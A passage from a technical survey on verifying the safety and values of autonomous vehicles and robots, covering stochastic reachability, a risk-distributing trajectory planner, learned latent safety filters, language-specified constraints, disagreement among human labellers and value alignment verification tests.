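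This is a problem for reachability tools because an over-approximation may contain runs that the real system does not have, so a proof of deniability could depend on a healthy passenger's run that can never happen. Self-composition does not work for these requirements either. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025) describes alternatives, including one that treats the search for a matching run as a game. That method can miss a match because the player must choose each step after seeing only the beginning of the other run.

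Checking a fixed set of recordings is easier. *Conformance Relations and Hyperproperties for Doping Detection in Time and Space* (2020) presents a method for checking recorded signals, even when a matching run must exist for the requirement to hold. The result covers only those recordings.

### Counting how often a goal comes first

No single position or speed breaks the goal suggested by Rakow and colleagues, of putting the environment before efficiency for more than half the distance, but distance counters turn it into a set of states to avoid. Let s be the total distance and e the distance driven with the environment first:

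ṡ = v in every mode; ė = v in modes that put the environment first, and ė = 0 in all others.

For a 10 km trip, the unsafe set contains every state with s = 10 km and e ≤ 5 km. If the reachable values of e at the end of the trip run from 5.2 to 7 km, the car meets the goal on every possible trip. If they run from 4.8 to 7 km, the check fails.

A backward analysis shows when it is too late to meet the goal. A car that has driven 6 km, only 1 km of it with the environment first, can reach at most 5 km by the end, which is not more than half. In general, the car can no longer succeed once

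e + (10 − s) ≤ 5.

A safety filter could switch the car to an environment-first mode just before this happens.

The counter e behaves like a stopwatch that runs only in some modes, and even one stopwatch can make reachability undecidable. A tool can still compute an over-approximation for a trip of limited length. A requirement over the car's whole life, with no end date, is harder to check because the car could always make up for its record later. Setting a fixed period solves this problem, as a deadline does for stopping. To check every stretch of ten whole kilometres, the model could keep a separate count for each of the last ten kilometres.

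The difficulty with frequencies therefore depends mostly on what the engineer includes in the state. The same method works for courtesy, such as a requirement that a car let in at least one of every five drivers waiting to merge. But a requirement on the average over a whole fleet is again a hyperproperty, and one car's counters are not enough to check it. The counters also cannot show why half is the right share.

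### How likely is the harm?

Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s is 40 m from a queue of stationary cars. It can stop in time if it brakes at 6 m/s². If ice limits its braking to 4 m/s², it hits the queue at 8.9 m/s. The result of an ordinary analysis that allows for ice is a possible collision, whether the road is icy on one drive in ten or one in a million. As in the earlier braking example, the speed of the impact doesn't change the result either.

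Stochastic reachability assigns probabilities to the disturbances and computes how likely the system is to enter the unsafe set. For a system that moves in discrete steps, let pₖ(x) be the lowest probability of entering the unsafe set within k steps that any controller can achieve from state x. This is 1 if x is already unsafe. For every other state, p₀(x) = 0 and

pₖ(x) = min over actions of E[pₖ₋₁(next state)],

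where E is the average over all disturbances, weighted by their probabilities. A program works backwards from the end of the time horizon, as it does for the value function in a Hamilton-Jacobi analysis, but with an average in place of the worst disturbance. If the chance of ice is 0.1% and the car brakes fully, the probability of a collision in the example is 0.1%.

An engineer can turn a collision probability into a yes-or-no check by choosing a limit. If the limit is one in 10,000, the states to avoid are those with a higher collision probability. The engineer can also set different limits for gentle and violent impacts by defining an unsafe set for each range of impact speeds. The mathematics can therefore handle both chance and severity, although a grid still becomes too large when there are many variables.

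The repair requires probabilities that are often hard to find, especially for rare events, and someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. A limit on the total probability also does not determine who bears the risk. A car could stay within the limit by moving away from an oncoming truck and closer to a cyclist.

### A planner that distributes risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2023), in *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles*, present a planner that aims to distribute risk fairly among road users. At each time step, it works as follows:

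1. Generate many possible trajectories for the car.
2. Estimate the risk that each trajectory creates for each road user.
3. Sort the trajectories into four levels: physically impossible, leading to a collision, above the maximum acceptable risk, and valid.
4. From the best level available, choose the trajectory with the lowest cost.

The risk to a road user is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would cause, on a scale from 0 to 1. Geisslinger and colleagues take the highest value of this product along the trajectory. Harm depends mainly on how much a collision changes a person's speed. For road user A, hit by road user B, this change is

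Δv_A = m_B/(m_A + m_B) · √(v_A² + v_B² − 2v_A v_B cos α),

where m stands for mass, v for speed and α for the angle of the collision. If a 1,500 kg car hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian at 10 m/s, the pedestrian's speed changes by 9.5 m/s and the car's by 0.5 m/s. The planner converts this change into harm using US crash data on serious injuries. It ignores age and gender.

Five principles guide the choice:

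| Principle | Effect on the choice |
|---|---|
| Bayes | Adds the average risk of all road users to the cost |
| Equality | Adds the average difference in risk between pairs of road users |
| Maximin | Adds the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely |
| Responsibility | Gives less weight to the risk of those who are responsible for it |
| Maximum acceptable risk | Excludes trajectories above a limit if a valid one is available |

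The first four form a weighted sum:

J = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − w_B·J_R.

For valid trajectories, the planner adds costs for discomfort and lost time. If no trajectory is valid, only risk counts.

The principles can favour different trajectories. Suppose there are three options and nobody is responsible for the danger, with these invented numbers:

| Trajectory | Passenger's risk | Cyclist's risk | Average | Difference | Greatest harm |
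|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.2 |

The Bayes principle favours A, equality favours B and maximin favours C. With equal weights, C has the lowest total cost, because the greatest harm is numerically much larger than the risks. To compensate, Geisslinger and colleagues raise the greatest harm to a power γ of at least 1. If γ is 10, the planner chooses B, and the cyclist's risk falls from 0.006 to 0.003. A technical-looking exponent can therefore halve one person's risk and increase another's by half.

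Geisslinger and colleagues compared their ethical planner, with equal weights, to two others in 2,000 simulated scenarios from several countries. Some scenarios came from recorded traffic, and others were critical situations designed by hand. A "selfish" planner minimised only the risk to its own car, and a standard planner ignored risk. They looked at the 100 highest risk values for each group of road users. The risk to the car itself was similar with the ethical and selfish planners, but the ethical planner created much lower risks for others, especially pedestrians and cyclists. These two groups still faced higher risks than the car's occupants.

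This comparison somewhat favours the ethical planner, because it uses the same risk estimates that the planner minimises. Harm in simulated accidents is a more independent measure, but it showed a less clear difference between the ethical and selfish planners for people outside the car. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents. When the study came out, TUM, the university where they developed the planner, intended to test it on the road with a research vehicle called EDGAR (TUM, 2023).

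The planner uses reachable sets to assign responsibility. For each road user, it computes the area they could reach while obeying the traffic rules. If a possible collision lies inside a cyclist's area, the cyclist is not breaking a rule by being there. If it lies outside, either the cyclist cannot get there, or they would have to break a rule, in which case the planner gives less weight to their risk but never ignores it completely. Motor vehicles also carry a small share of responsibility however they behave, because their mass and speed endanger others.

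Geisslinger and colleagues left the responsibility principle out of their evaluation on 2,000 scenarios because the simulated road users did not react to the car. How much responsibility a given violation deserves also remains open. They leave the weights and the maximum acceptable risk to a social consensus.

### What sensors cannot measure

Suppose a care robot lifts a patient out of bed on two mornings with identical movements and forces, but on the second morning the patient does not want to get up. If the state contains only physical quantities, and these are the same on both mornings, no unsafe set can include one morning without the other. Agreeing that consent matters or using a faster computer would not supply the missing information.

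The usual fix is a proxy, something measurable that stands in for the value. The robot could require the patient to press a button, and an engineer could prove that the robot never lifts anyone who has not pressed the button within the last minute. The robot could still lift a patient who pressed it by mistake or under pressure, or who has since had second thoughts. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026), a review of 172 papers, describes the use of proxies as a key step in turning abstract values into something a system can act on.

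Sometimes a designer can protect a person's inner state without measuring it. Rakow and colleagues discuss a car that overtakes cyclists too closely and cannot detect their discomfort. They suggest teaching the car to recognise signs of discomfort, stopping it from overtaking closely, or giving travel time a lower priority. Only the first option requires the car to detect something new. A ban on close overtaking is easy to check, but it also applies to cyclists who would not have minded.

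A person's reasons for acting are as hard to observe as their feelings. Geisslinger and colleagues point out the moral difference between a pedestrian who runs into the road carelessly and one who is running for their life. If both follow the same path at the same speed, the researchers' planner would assign them the same responsibility.

The vehicle's own reasons can be easier to check. Some decision-making programs store explicit goals and beliefs, which are then part of the state. A model checker can prove that such a program never chooses an action it has recorded as dangerous when a safe one is available, though this proof does not show that the program's beliefs are correct. A neural network that maps images directly to steering commands has no explicit goals or beliefs to check.

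### Whose values, and for how long?

Some disagreements are only about a number. If three groups of cyclists want gaps of at least 1.5, 2 and 2.5 m, a proof that the gap is always at least 2.5 m satisfies all of them. The engineer can treat the threshold like an uncertain braking rate and plan for the strictest value. However, drivers then have to wait longer behind cyclists.

No such solution exists when people disagree about which goal comes first. Suppose three equally large groups rank the goals for overtaking on a narrow road as follows:

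| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclists | Clearance | Staying behind the centre line | Avoiding delay |
| Oncoming drivers | Staying behind the centre line | Avoiding delay | Clearance |
| Passengers | Avoiding delay | Clearance | Staying behind the centre line |

Two of the three groups rank clearance above the centre line, two rank the centre line above delay, and two rank delay above clearance. Whichever goal is ranked first, a majority would rank another above it. Because of this problem, known as Condorcet's paradox, even complete information about everyone's preferences may not produce an obvious ranking.

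Researchers at the University of Barcelona (2022) study ways to combine different value systems into a consensus that an autonomous system could follow. Such a method always gives an answer if its designers include a rule for breaking ties and cycles. But people may object to that rule as strongly as they object to one another's rankings, and the consensus may match nobody's values. McKinlay and colleagues find no single ethical theory in the literature that suits every case.

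Values also change, and McKinlay and colleagues describe changes on very different timescales. A care robot may need different priorities as soon as it leaves a patient and meets a nurse. A social media user who once wanted entertainment may later want to protect their mental health. Over generations, societies that once accepted duels as a defence of honour outlawed them.

An engineer can include the first kind of change in a hybrid automaton, with one mode for patients and another for nurses. Slower changes require a new specification. A proof that a car always leaves cyclists at least 2 m is still enough if the public later accepts 1.5 m, but not if it comes to expect 2.5 m. Rerunning the analysis may take only minutes, but agreeing on the new distance and updating every car takes longer. McKinlay and colleagues warn that old systems can become so embedded that they are difficult to replace.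 They also point out that autonomous systems may change people's values. If cars pass closely, a later survey could support a smaller gap partly because cyclists had become used to it.

### Could enough variables encode any value?

One could object that all these obstacles come from leaving too much out of the state, and that with enough variables, any value would become a set of states to avoid. Some researchers describe values in terms of states. *Measuring Value Alignment* (2023), for example, measures how well a rule fits a value by how the rule changes preferences over moves between states. Clarkson and Schneider also note that a rich enough notion of state can represent many descriptions of a system.

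The objection is right about frequencies and about comparisons between a few drives, since counters and extra copies are just more variables. It can even be extended to averages over all drives by treating the whole probability distribution of a car's positions and speeds as a single, much larger state. But describing a distribution generally takes infinitely many numbers, while tools for nonlinear systems usually handle tens of variables. Clarkson and Schneider give another example of a requirement that no fixed number of copies is enough to check. A system may split secrets into any number of shares, and must never reveal all the shares of a secret across its runs. Checking this for a secret with 50 shares requires 50 copies, and other secrets may have more shares.

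Adding a variable is also not enough, because the analysis needs a rule for how the variable changes. Suppose an engineer adds a cyclist's fear, on a scale from 0 to 10. Without such a rule, the analysis has to allow every value at every moment, so it can never prove that fear stays below 5. If the engineer assumes that fear rises by one point for every 10 cm of missing clearance, the proof might succeed, but it would be about clearance and would apply to fear only if the assumed rule is correct.

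Adding one variable to the state is enough to express any value as a set of states to avoid. The variable is 1 when a situation is acceptable and 0 when it is not, and the unsafe set contains every state in which it is 0. This encoding always exists, but all the difficulty is now in writing the rule that sets the variable, because that rule must determine which situations are acceptable.

*Reflexive Design for Fairness and Other Human Values in Formal Models* (2020) proposes two tests for a formal model of a value. The model must bear a reasonable relation to the value, and people must use it for a purpose that supports the value. The paper adds that everyone affected should be able to draw meaningful conclusions from the model. A system could pass every reachability check on a variable called "acceptable" even if the variable fails both tests. Whether the variable passes them depends on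 where the rule that defines it comes from, which could be a committee, a court or a program trained on people's judgements.

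## Can constraints learned from people replace written ones?

A program trained on people's judgements can supply a rule that nobody knows how to write down. Suppose a robot arm has to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling any. Anyone can recognise a spill in a photograph, but a written definition would refer to the position of every sweet, and the robot's cameras cannot see into the bag. Equations for how a soft bag folds would be even harder to write. Nakamura and colleagues replace the definition and the equations with neural networks, which learn from recordings what a spill looks like and how the scene changes when the arm moves. They then use this learned model to compute the states from which the arm can no longer prevent a spill, and call the result a latent safety filter.

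### From labelled images to an unsafe set

The learned model of the scene is called a world model. Its encoder combines each camera image with the model's previous prediction to produce a list of numbers z, called the latent state. A transition model predicts the next latent state from the current one and the robot's action. Training these two parts requires recordings of the robot but no labels.

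People then label images from the recordings as acceptable or as failures. From these labels, another network learns a margin function ℓ, which should be positive for acceptable images and negative for failures. For a chosen number δ, training minimises the sum of

- the average of max(0, δ − ℓ(z)) over the acceptable images, and
- the average of max(0, δ + ℓ(z)) over the failures.

An acceptable image adds nothing to this sum if its score is at least δ, and a failure adds nothing if its score is −δ or lower. The unsafe set contains every latent state with a negative score, so ℓ takes the place of the distance to the wall from the braking example.

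The value function follows from almost the same rule as before:

V(z) = (1 − γ)ℓ(z) + γ min( ℓ(z), max over actions of E[V(next z)] ).

The number γ is slightly below 1, which makes the repeated updates converge to a single answer. E is the average over the model's predictions, and it replaces the worst-case disturbance of the Hamilton-Jacobi game, so an unlikely but bad outcome may have little effect on the result.

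In one experiment, the latent state has 544 numbers, far too many for a grid. A program therefore tries actions in the world model and adjusts a neural network until the network roughly satisfies the equation. The filter intervenes slightly before the value reaches zero, to allow for numerical errors and delays.

### A car, some blocks and a bag of sweets

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the method on a problem with a known answer. A simulated car drives at 1 m/s and must steer around a circular obstacle with a 0.5 m radius. The problem has only three variables, so a grid solution shows which states are really safe. The filter received only images and the car's heading, and learned from 2,000 recordings of random driving.

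The image-based filter had an F1 score of 0.984 out of 1, which combines the share of states classified as safe that are safe with the share of safe states that the filter recognises. A filter trained in the same way on the car's true position scored 0.987. In tests from 250 starting states where the car could still avoid the obstacle, it did so in 240 with the image-based filter and 246 with the other. A computer produced the labels from the car's true position, so the result shows how well the method works when the labels are correct, not how well people label.

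In the second test, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from a narrow gap between two red ones. It could touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. In one recorded run, the red blocks had fallen by step 28, but the value function already classified the state as unsafe at step 14, when they began to tip. Nakamura and colleagues compared their filter with one that estimates the risk of failure and intervenes above a chosen limit. Each controller made 50 attempts:

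| Controller | Lifted the block safely | Knocked over a red block | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Risk filter, limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Risk filter, limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The test with the bag of sweets used a real robot arm. The researchers trained the world model on 1,300 recordings, including 150 in which the arm picked up the bag and spilled sweets, and labelled the images by hand. To get a controller that would fail often, they trained one to imitate a person lifting the bag by its closed end. They sealed the opening for these demonstrations so that nothing fell out.

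With an open bag, this controller spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. The filter reduced that to 4 of 15, a drop of 63.6%, and three of those four spills involved a single sweet. Because there were only 15 runs, the true failure rate with the filter could be anywhere from about 8% to 55%, at 95% confidence. The size of the reduction also depends on how bad the controller was. A controller trained on good demonstrations spilled one sweet in 15 runs, with or without the filter.

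### What remains of the guarantee

Nakamura and colleagues claim no formal guarantee for their filter because they compute the value function only approximately. Even if they could compute it perfectly, the guarantee would hold only relative to the world model's training data and the labels.

Gaps in the data can make the filter too cautious. When the recordings of the simulated car contained no right turns, the filter classified states as unsafe if turning right was the only way to avoid the obstacle. Gaps can also make the filter miss dangers. The filter for the sweets had learned from red Skittles bags. It still worked with green and purple ones, and with a black cloth on the table, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag made of stiffer material. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder recognised these bags as similar to the Skittles bags, but the transition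 model had never learned how they move.

The world model also has to learn from some failures, since it cannot predict a kind of outcome that is missing from its data. Spilling sweets 150 times to collect that data does no harm, but nobody could deliberately make cars hit pedestrians to record the collisions.

### Noticing when the model is wrong

A world model can make an unfamiliar danger look harmless. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained a world model on recordings in which a simulated car never entered a forbidden area. When they used the model to predict a drive into that area, the predicted car jumped to a safe place. A filter based on this prediction would let the car drive in.

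Their method, UNISafe, trains several networks to predict the next latent state. The networks tend to agree about situations that are common in the data and to disagree about others. If u is the amount of disagreement and ε the highest acceptable amount, the margin function becomes

min( ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) ),

where κ is a positive constant. An unfamiliar state therefore counts as a failure even if it looks acceptable. Conformal prediction, the method used earlier to bound sensor errors, sets ε from recordings that the networks have not seen.

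In a simulation with 1,000 different starts, a robot arm had to pull out the middle block of a stack of three without toppling the top one. It failed in 41% of runs without a filter, 30% with the plain latent filter and 20% with UNISafe. But UNISafe overrode the controller 38% of the time, compared with 7% for the plain filter. The conformal guarantee limits how often UNISafe wrongly flags a familiar situation as unfamiliar, but it does not ensure that UNISafe detects unfamiliar ones.

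Checking whether networks disagree can miss errors, because networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake. In a test from *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026), a simulated car entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in the recordings, and the networks' predictions kept agreeing until it crashed. Cao and Bansal's filter instead compares each prediction with what the cameras show a moment later. If recent predictions were off by up to q, the filter searches all latent states within q of the next prediction, with q capped at a fixed maximum, and uses the lowest value it finds.

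Cao and Bansal tested four filters in 480 runs on a real arm that throws a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When images reached the world model ten steps (two thirds of a second) late, the new filter rescued twice as many failing runs as the best earlier filter. They also prove a limit on how often the prediction error exceeds the distance searched, but it is loose. With the settings used on the real arm, it ensures with 75% probability that the error stays within that distance for at least 55% of a long run. They call the method reactive because it becomes more cautious only after a prediction has been wrong, and they give no formal guarantee of safety.

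### Constraints from a picture or a sentence

These filters learn a single, fixed definition of failure. But a person may want a robot to keep one end of a table clear today and the other end tomorrow. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user supply an image of the unwanted outcome. The unsafe set contains every latent state that is similar enough to the image.

Conformal prediction sets how similar two images must be to count as a match. It uses pairs of images labelled as alike or not, and chooses a threshold that catches a given share of the matching pairs. For a simulated car, the same filter was calibrated to treat positions within 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5 m of the pictured one as failures, and the car's closest approach averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 m respectively. These labels came from measured positions, so the test shows that the filter can be calibrated to a consistent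 definition of failure, but not that users have one. The method also works only for images like those in the world model's training data.

Language is a more natural way to state a constraint. In Santos, Li and colleagues (2024), *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback*, a person can tell a floor robot, "Don't drive over the rug". The system works as follows:

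1. A vision-language model, a network that links words to parts of an image, draws a box around the rug in the camera image.
2. The program projects this box onto the floor and adds the area to the unsafe set.
3. It updates the Hamilton-Jacobi value function, starting from the previous solution to save time.

The robot's motion follows a known equation with three variables, so only the unsafe set is learned. A rug, for example, doesn't physically block the robot and counts as an obstacle only because its owner wants the robot to avoid it. In simulations of two homes, the filter with language was the only one of four systems that avoided both the physical obstacles and the areas the person had named.

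The size of the area the system marked off depended on how the person phrased the instruction. When told to avoid the "floormat and weights" in a home gym, the system marked an area 0.83 times the correct size. "Exercise station" produced an area four times too large. The first error is smaller but more dangerous, because the robot may drive over the part left unmarked. The timing of the instruction also mattered. Updating the value function took 3 seconds, and an instruction given 12 seconds into the drive came too late to keep the robot completely out of the area.

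*From Words to Safety* (2025) uses a language model to fit free-form instructions into constraint templates that engineers wrote in advance. An engineer can then read and check the completed template. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) instead trains a single filter that takes the instruction as an input. The filter reduced violations when a robot moved objects, wiped a table and stacked blocks, and it partly carried over to new instructions of the same types.

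People can also give feedback without describing the constraint. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), they only have to stop the robot when its behaviour becomes unsafe. The system learns from these stops when to give a warning, and conformal prediction ensures that it flags a chosen share of future errors.

### Do labels capture a value?

Although people readily agree that sweets on the table are a spill, Nakamura and colleagues still had to decide that a single sweet counts as a failure. They also had to decide that a block has fallen once it is within 1 radian (57 degrees) of the table. The labels in these experiments apply a rule that someone could state in a sentence, and the network recognises from images when the rule is broken.

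Rudeness is different because people disagree about the rule. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (2024) gives the example of a robot delivering food in a restaurant. Some diners are happy for it to come within a foot or two, while others want it to stay further away. The paper's method learns a boundary from a person's corrections, such as a push to one side. This suits a robot with one user, but a restaurant would need a separate boundary for each diner or a decision about whose boundary to use.

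Training on pooled labels makes that decision implicitly. Suppose 60 of 100 people find a scene acceptable and 40 find it rude, and the full dataset has equal numbers of each label. The training rule given above then favours a score of exactly δ for this scene. That is also a perfect score for a scene that everyone accepts, so the filter would treat the two scenes alike.

*Social Human Robot Embodied Conversation (SHREC) Dataset* (2025) reports that people judging the social behaviour of robots in conversation could not resolve their disagreements on 8.7% of the annotations. That is fairly low, but the labellers had practised together to reach a common standard. A later labeller who had only the written instructions and example videos also agreed closely with them, scoring 0.928. The agreement therefore partly reflects the instructions, and people without them might disagree more. A constraint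 learned from such labels still depends on a written one, in the labelling guidelines.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes three sources of disagreement in labels for chatbot answers: mistakes in doing the task, unclear guidelines and differences in values. Its examples come from language models acting as labellers, but the distinction also applies to people. Training can reduce mistakes and better guidelines can settle unclear cases, but neither would make the diners want the same distance.

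There seems to be no published experiment in which researchers trained a reachability filter on people's labels of a contested property, such as rudeness or unfairness, and then asked other people whether the robot behaved better. *Safe-SAGE* (2026) covers a similar subject with a filter that makes a robot keep further away from people than from objects and pass people in a socially suitable way, but the designers set these margins themselves. Labels on single images would also miss unequal treatment, since it involves more than one run.

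### Testing preferences with a few questions

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, also start from people's judgements, but they use them to test a robot instead of constraining it. They compare the test to a driving test, in which a few questions should be enough to show whether a robot's preferences match a person's. They assume that the robot scores each state s by a weighted sum of features:

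R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s).

The features φ could be the colour of a square on a grid or a car's distance from the lane centre, and the weights w set how much each feature matters. A robot is exactly aligned if every way of acting that is best under its weights is also best under the person's. The two sets of weights may differ, because doubling every weight, for example, does not change which ways of acting are best.

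One exact test uses an island on a grid. The tester values the green goal square at 50 points, each white square at −1 and each blue water square at −50. The tester asks the robot only two questions, each a choice between two routes. The first checks whether the robot prefers reaching the goal to crossing more white squares, and the second whether it prefers crossing white squares to crossing water.

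Each correct answer rules out some weights. To take a simplified case, suppose one route to the goal crosses four white squares, while another crosses two white squares and one blue one. Choosing the first route means that

4w_white > 2w_white + w_blue, or 2w_white > w_blue.

The tester's weights satisfy this, since −2 is greater than −50. A robot that gives water a weight of only −1 would choose the second route and fail. On the island, every set of weights that satisfies the inequalities from both questions produces routes that are also best for the tester. Two correct answers therefore prove that the robot is aligned everywhere on this grid, including squares the questions did not cover.

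The proof assumes that the robot always acts optimally for its weights, that its answers reflect those same weights, and that it shares the tester's features. If spray is not among the features, the tester cannot find out from any question whether a car gives weight to soaking cyclists. Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of questions is enough for an exact test if the tester can only watch what a robot does and knows nothing about how it chooses. A robot with an independent 90% chance of picking a correct action on each question would still have a 12% chance of passing a 20-question test.

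Most people could not write down their own weights, so Brown and colleagues used a program that showed pairs of short drives in a driving simulator, asked which was better, and built a test from the answers. They first tried this on simulated people with known weights. The best tests classified every set of robot weights correctly, and one needed only six of the original 100 questions.

When the researchers ran a small pilot study with their own preferences, accuracy peaked at 72%. They had aimed for a roughly equal mix of aligned and misaligned weights, so guessing would have been right about half the time. To decide which weights were really aligned, they judged whether the best drive under each set seemed reasonable. They call this procedure unjustified because it ignores situations that a reasonable driver would rarely get into.

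Passing such a test would not replace a reachability check. A robot on the island could prefer dry land and still be blown into the water, which the two questions do not cover. A filter could keep a robot out of the water even if the robot's weights were wrong, as long as someone had marked the water as unsafe.
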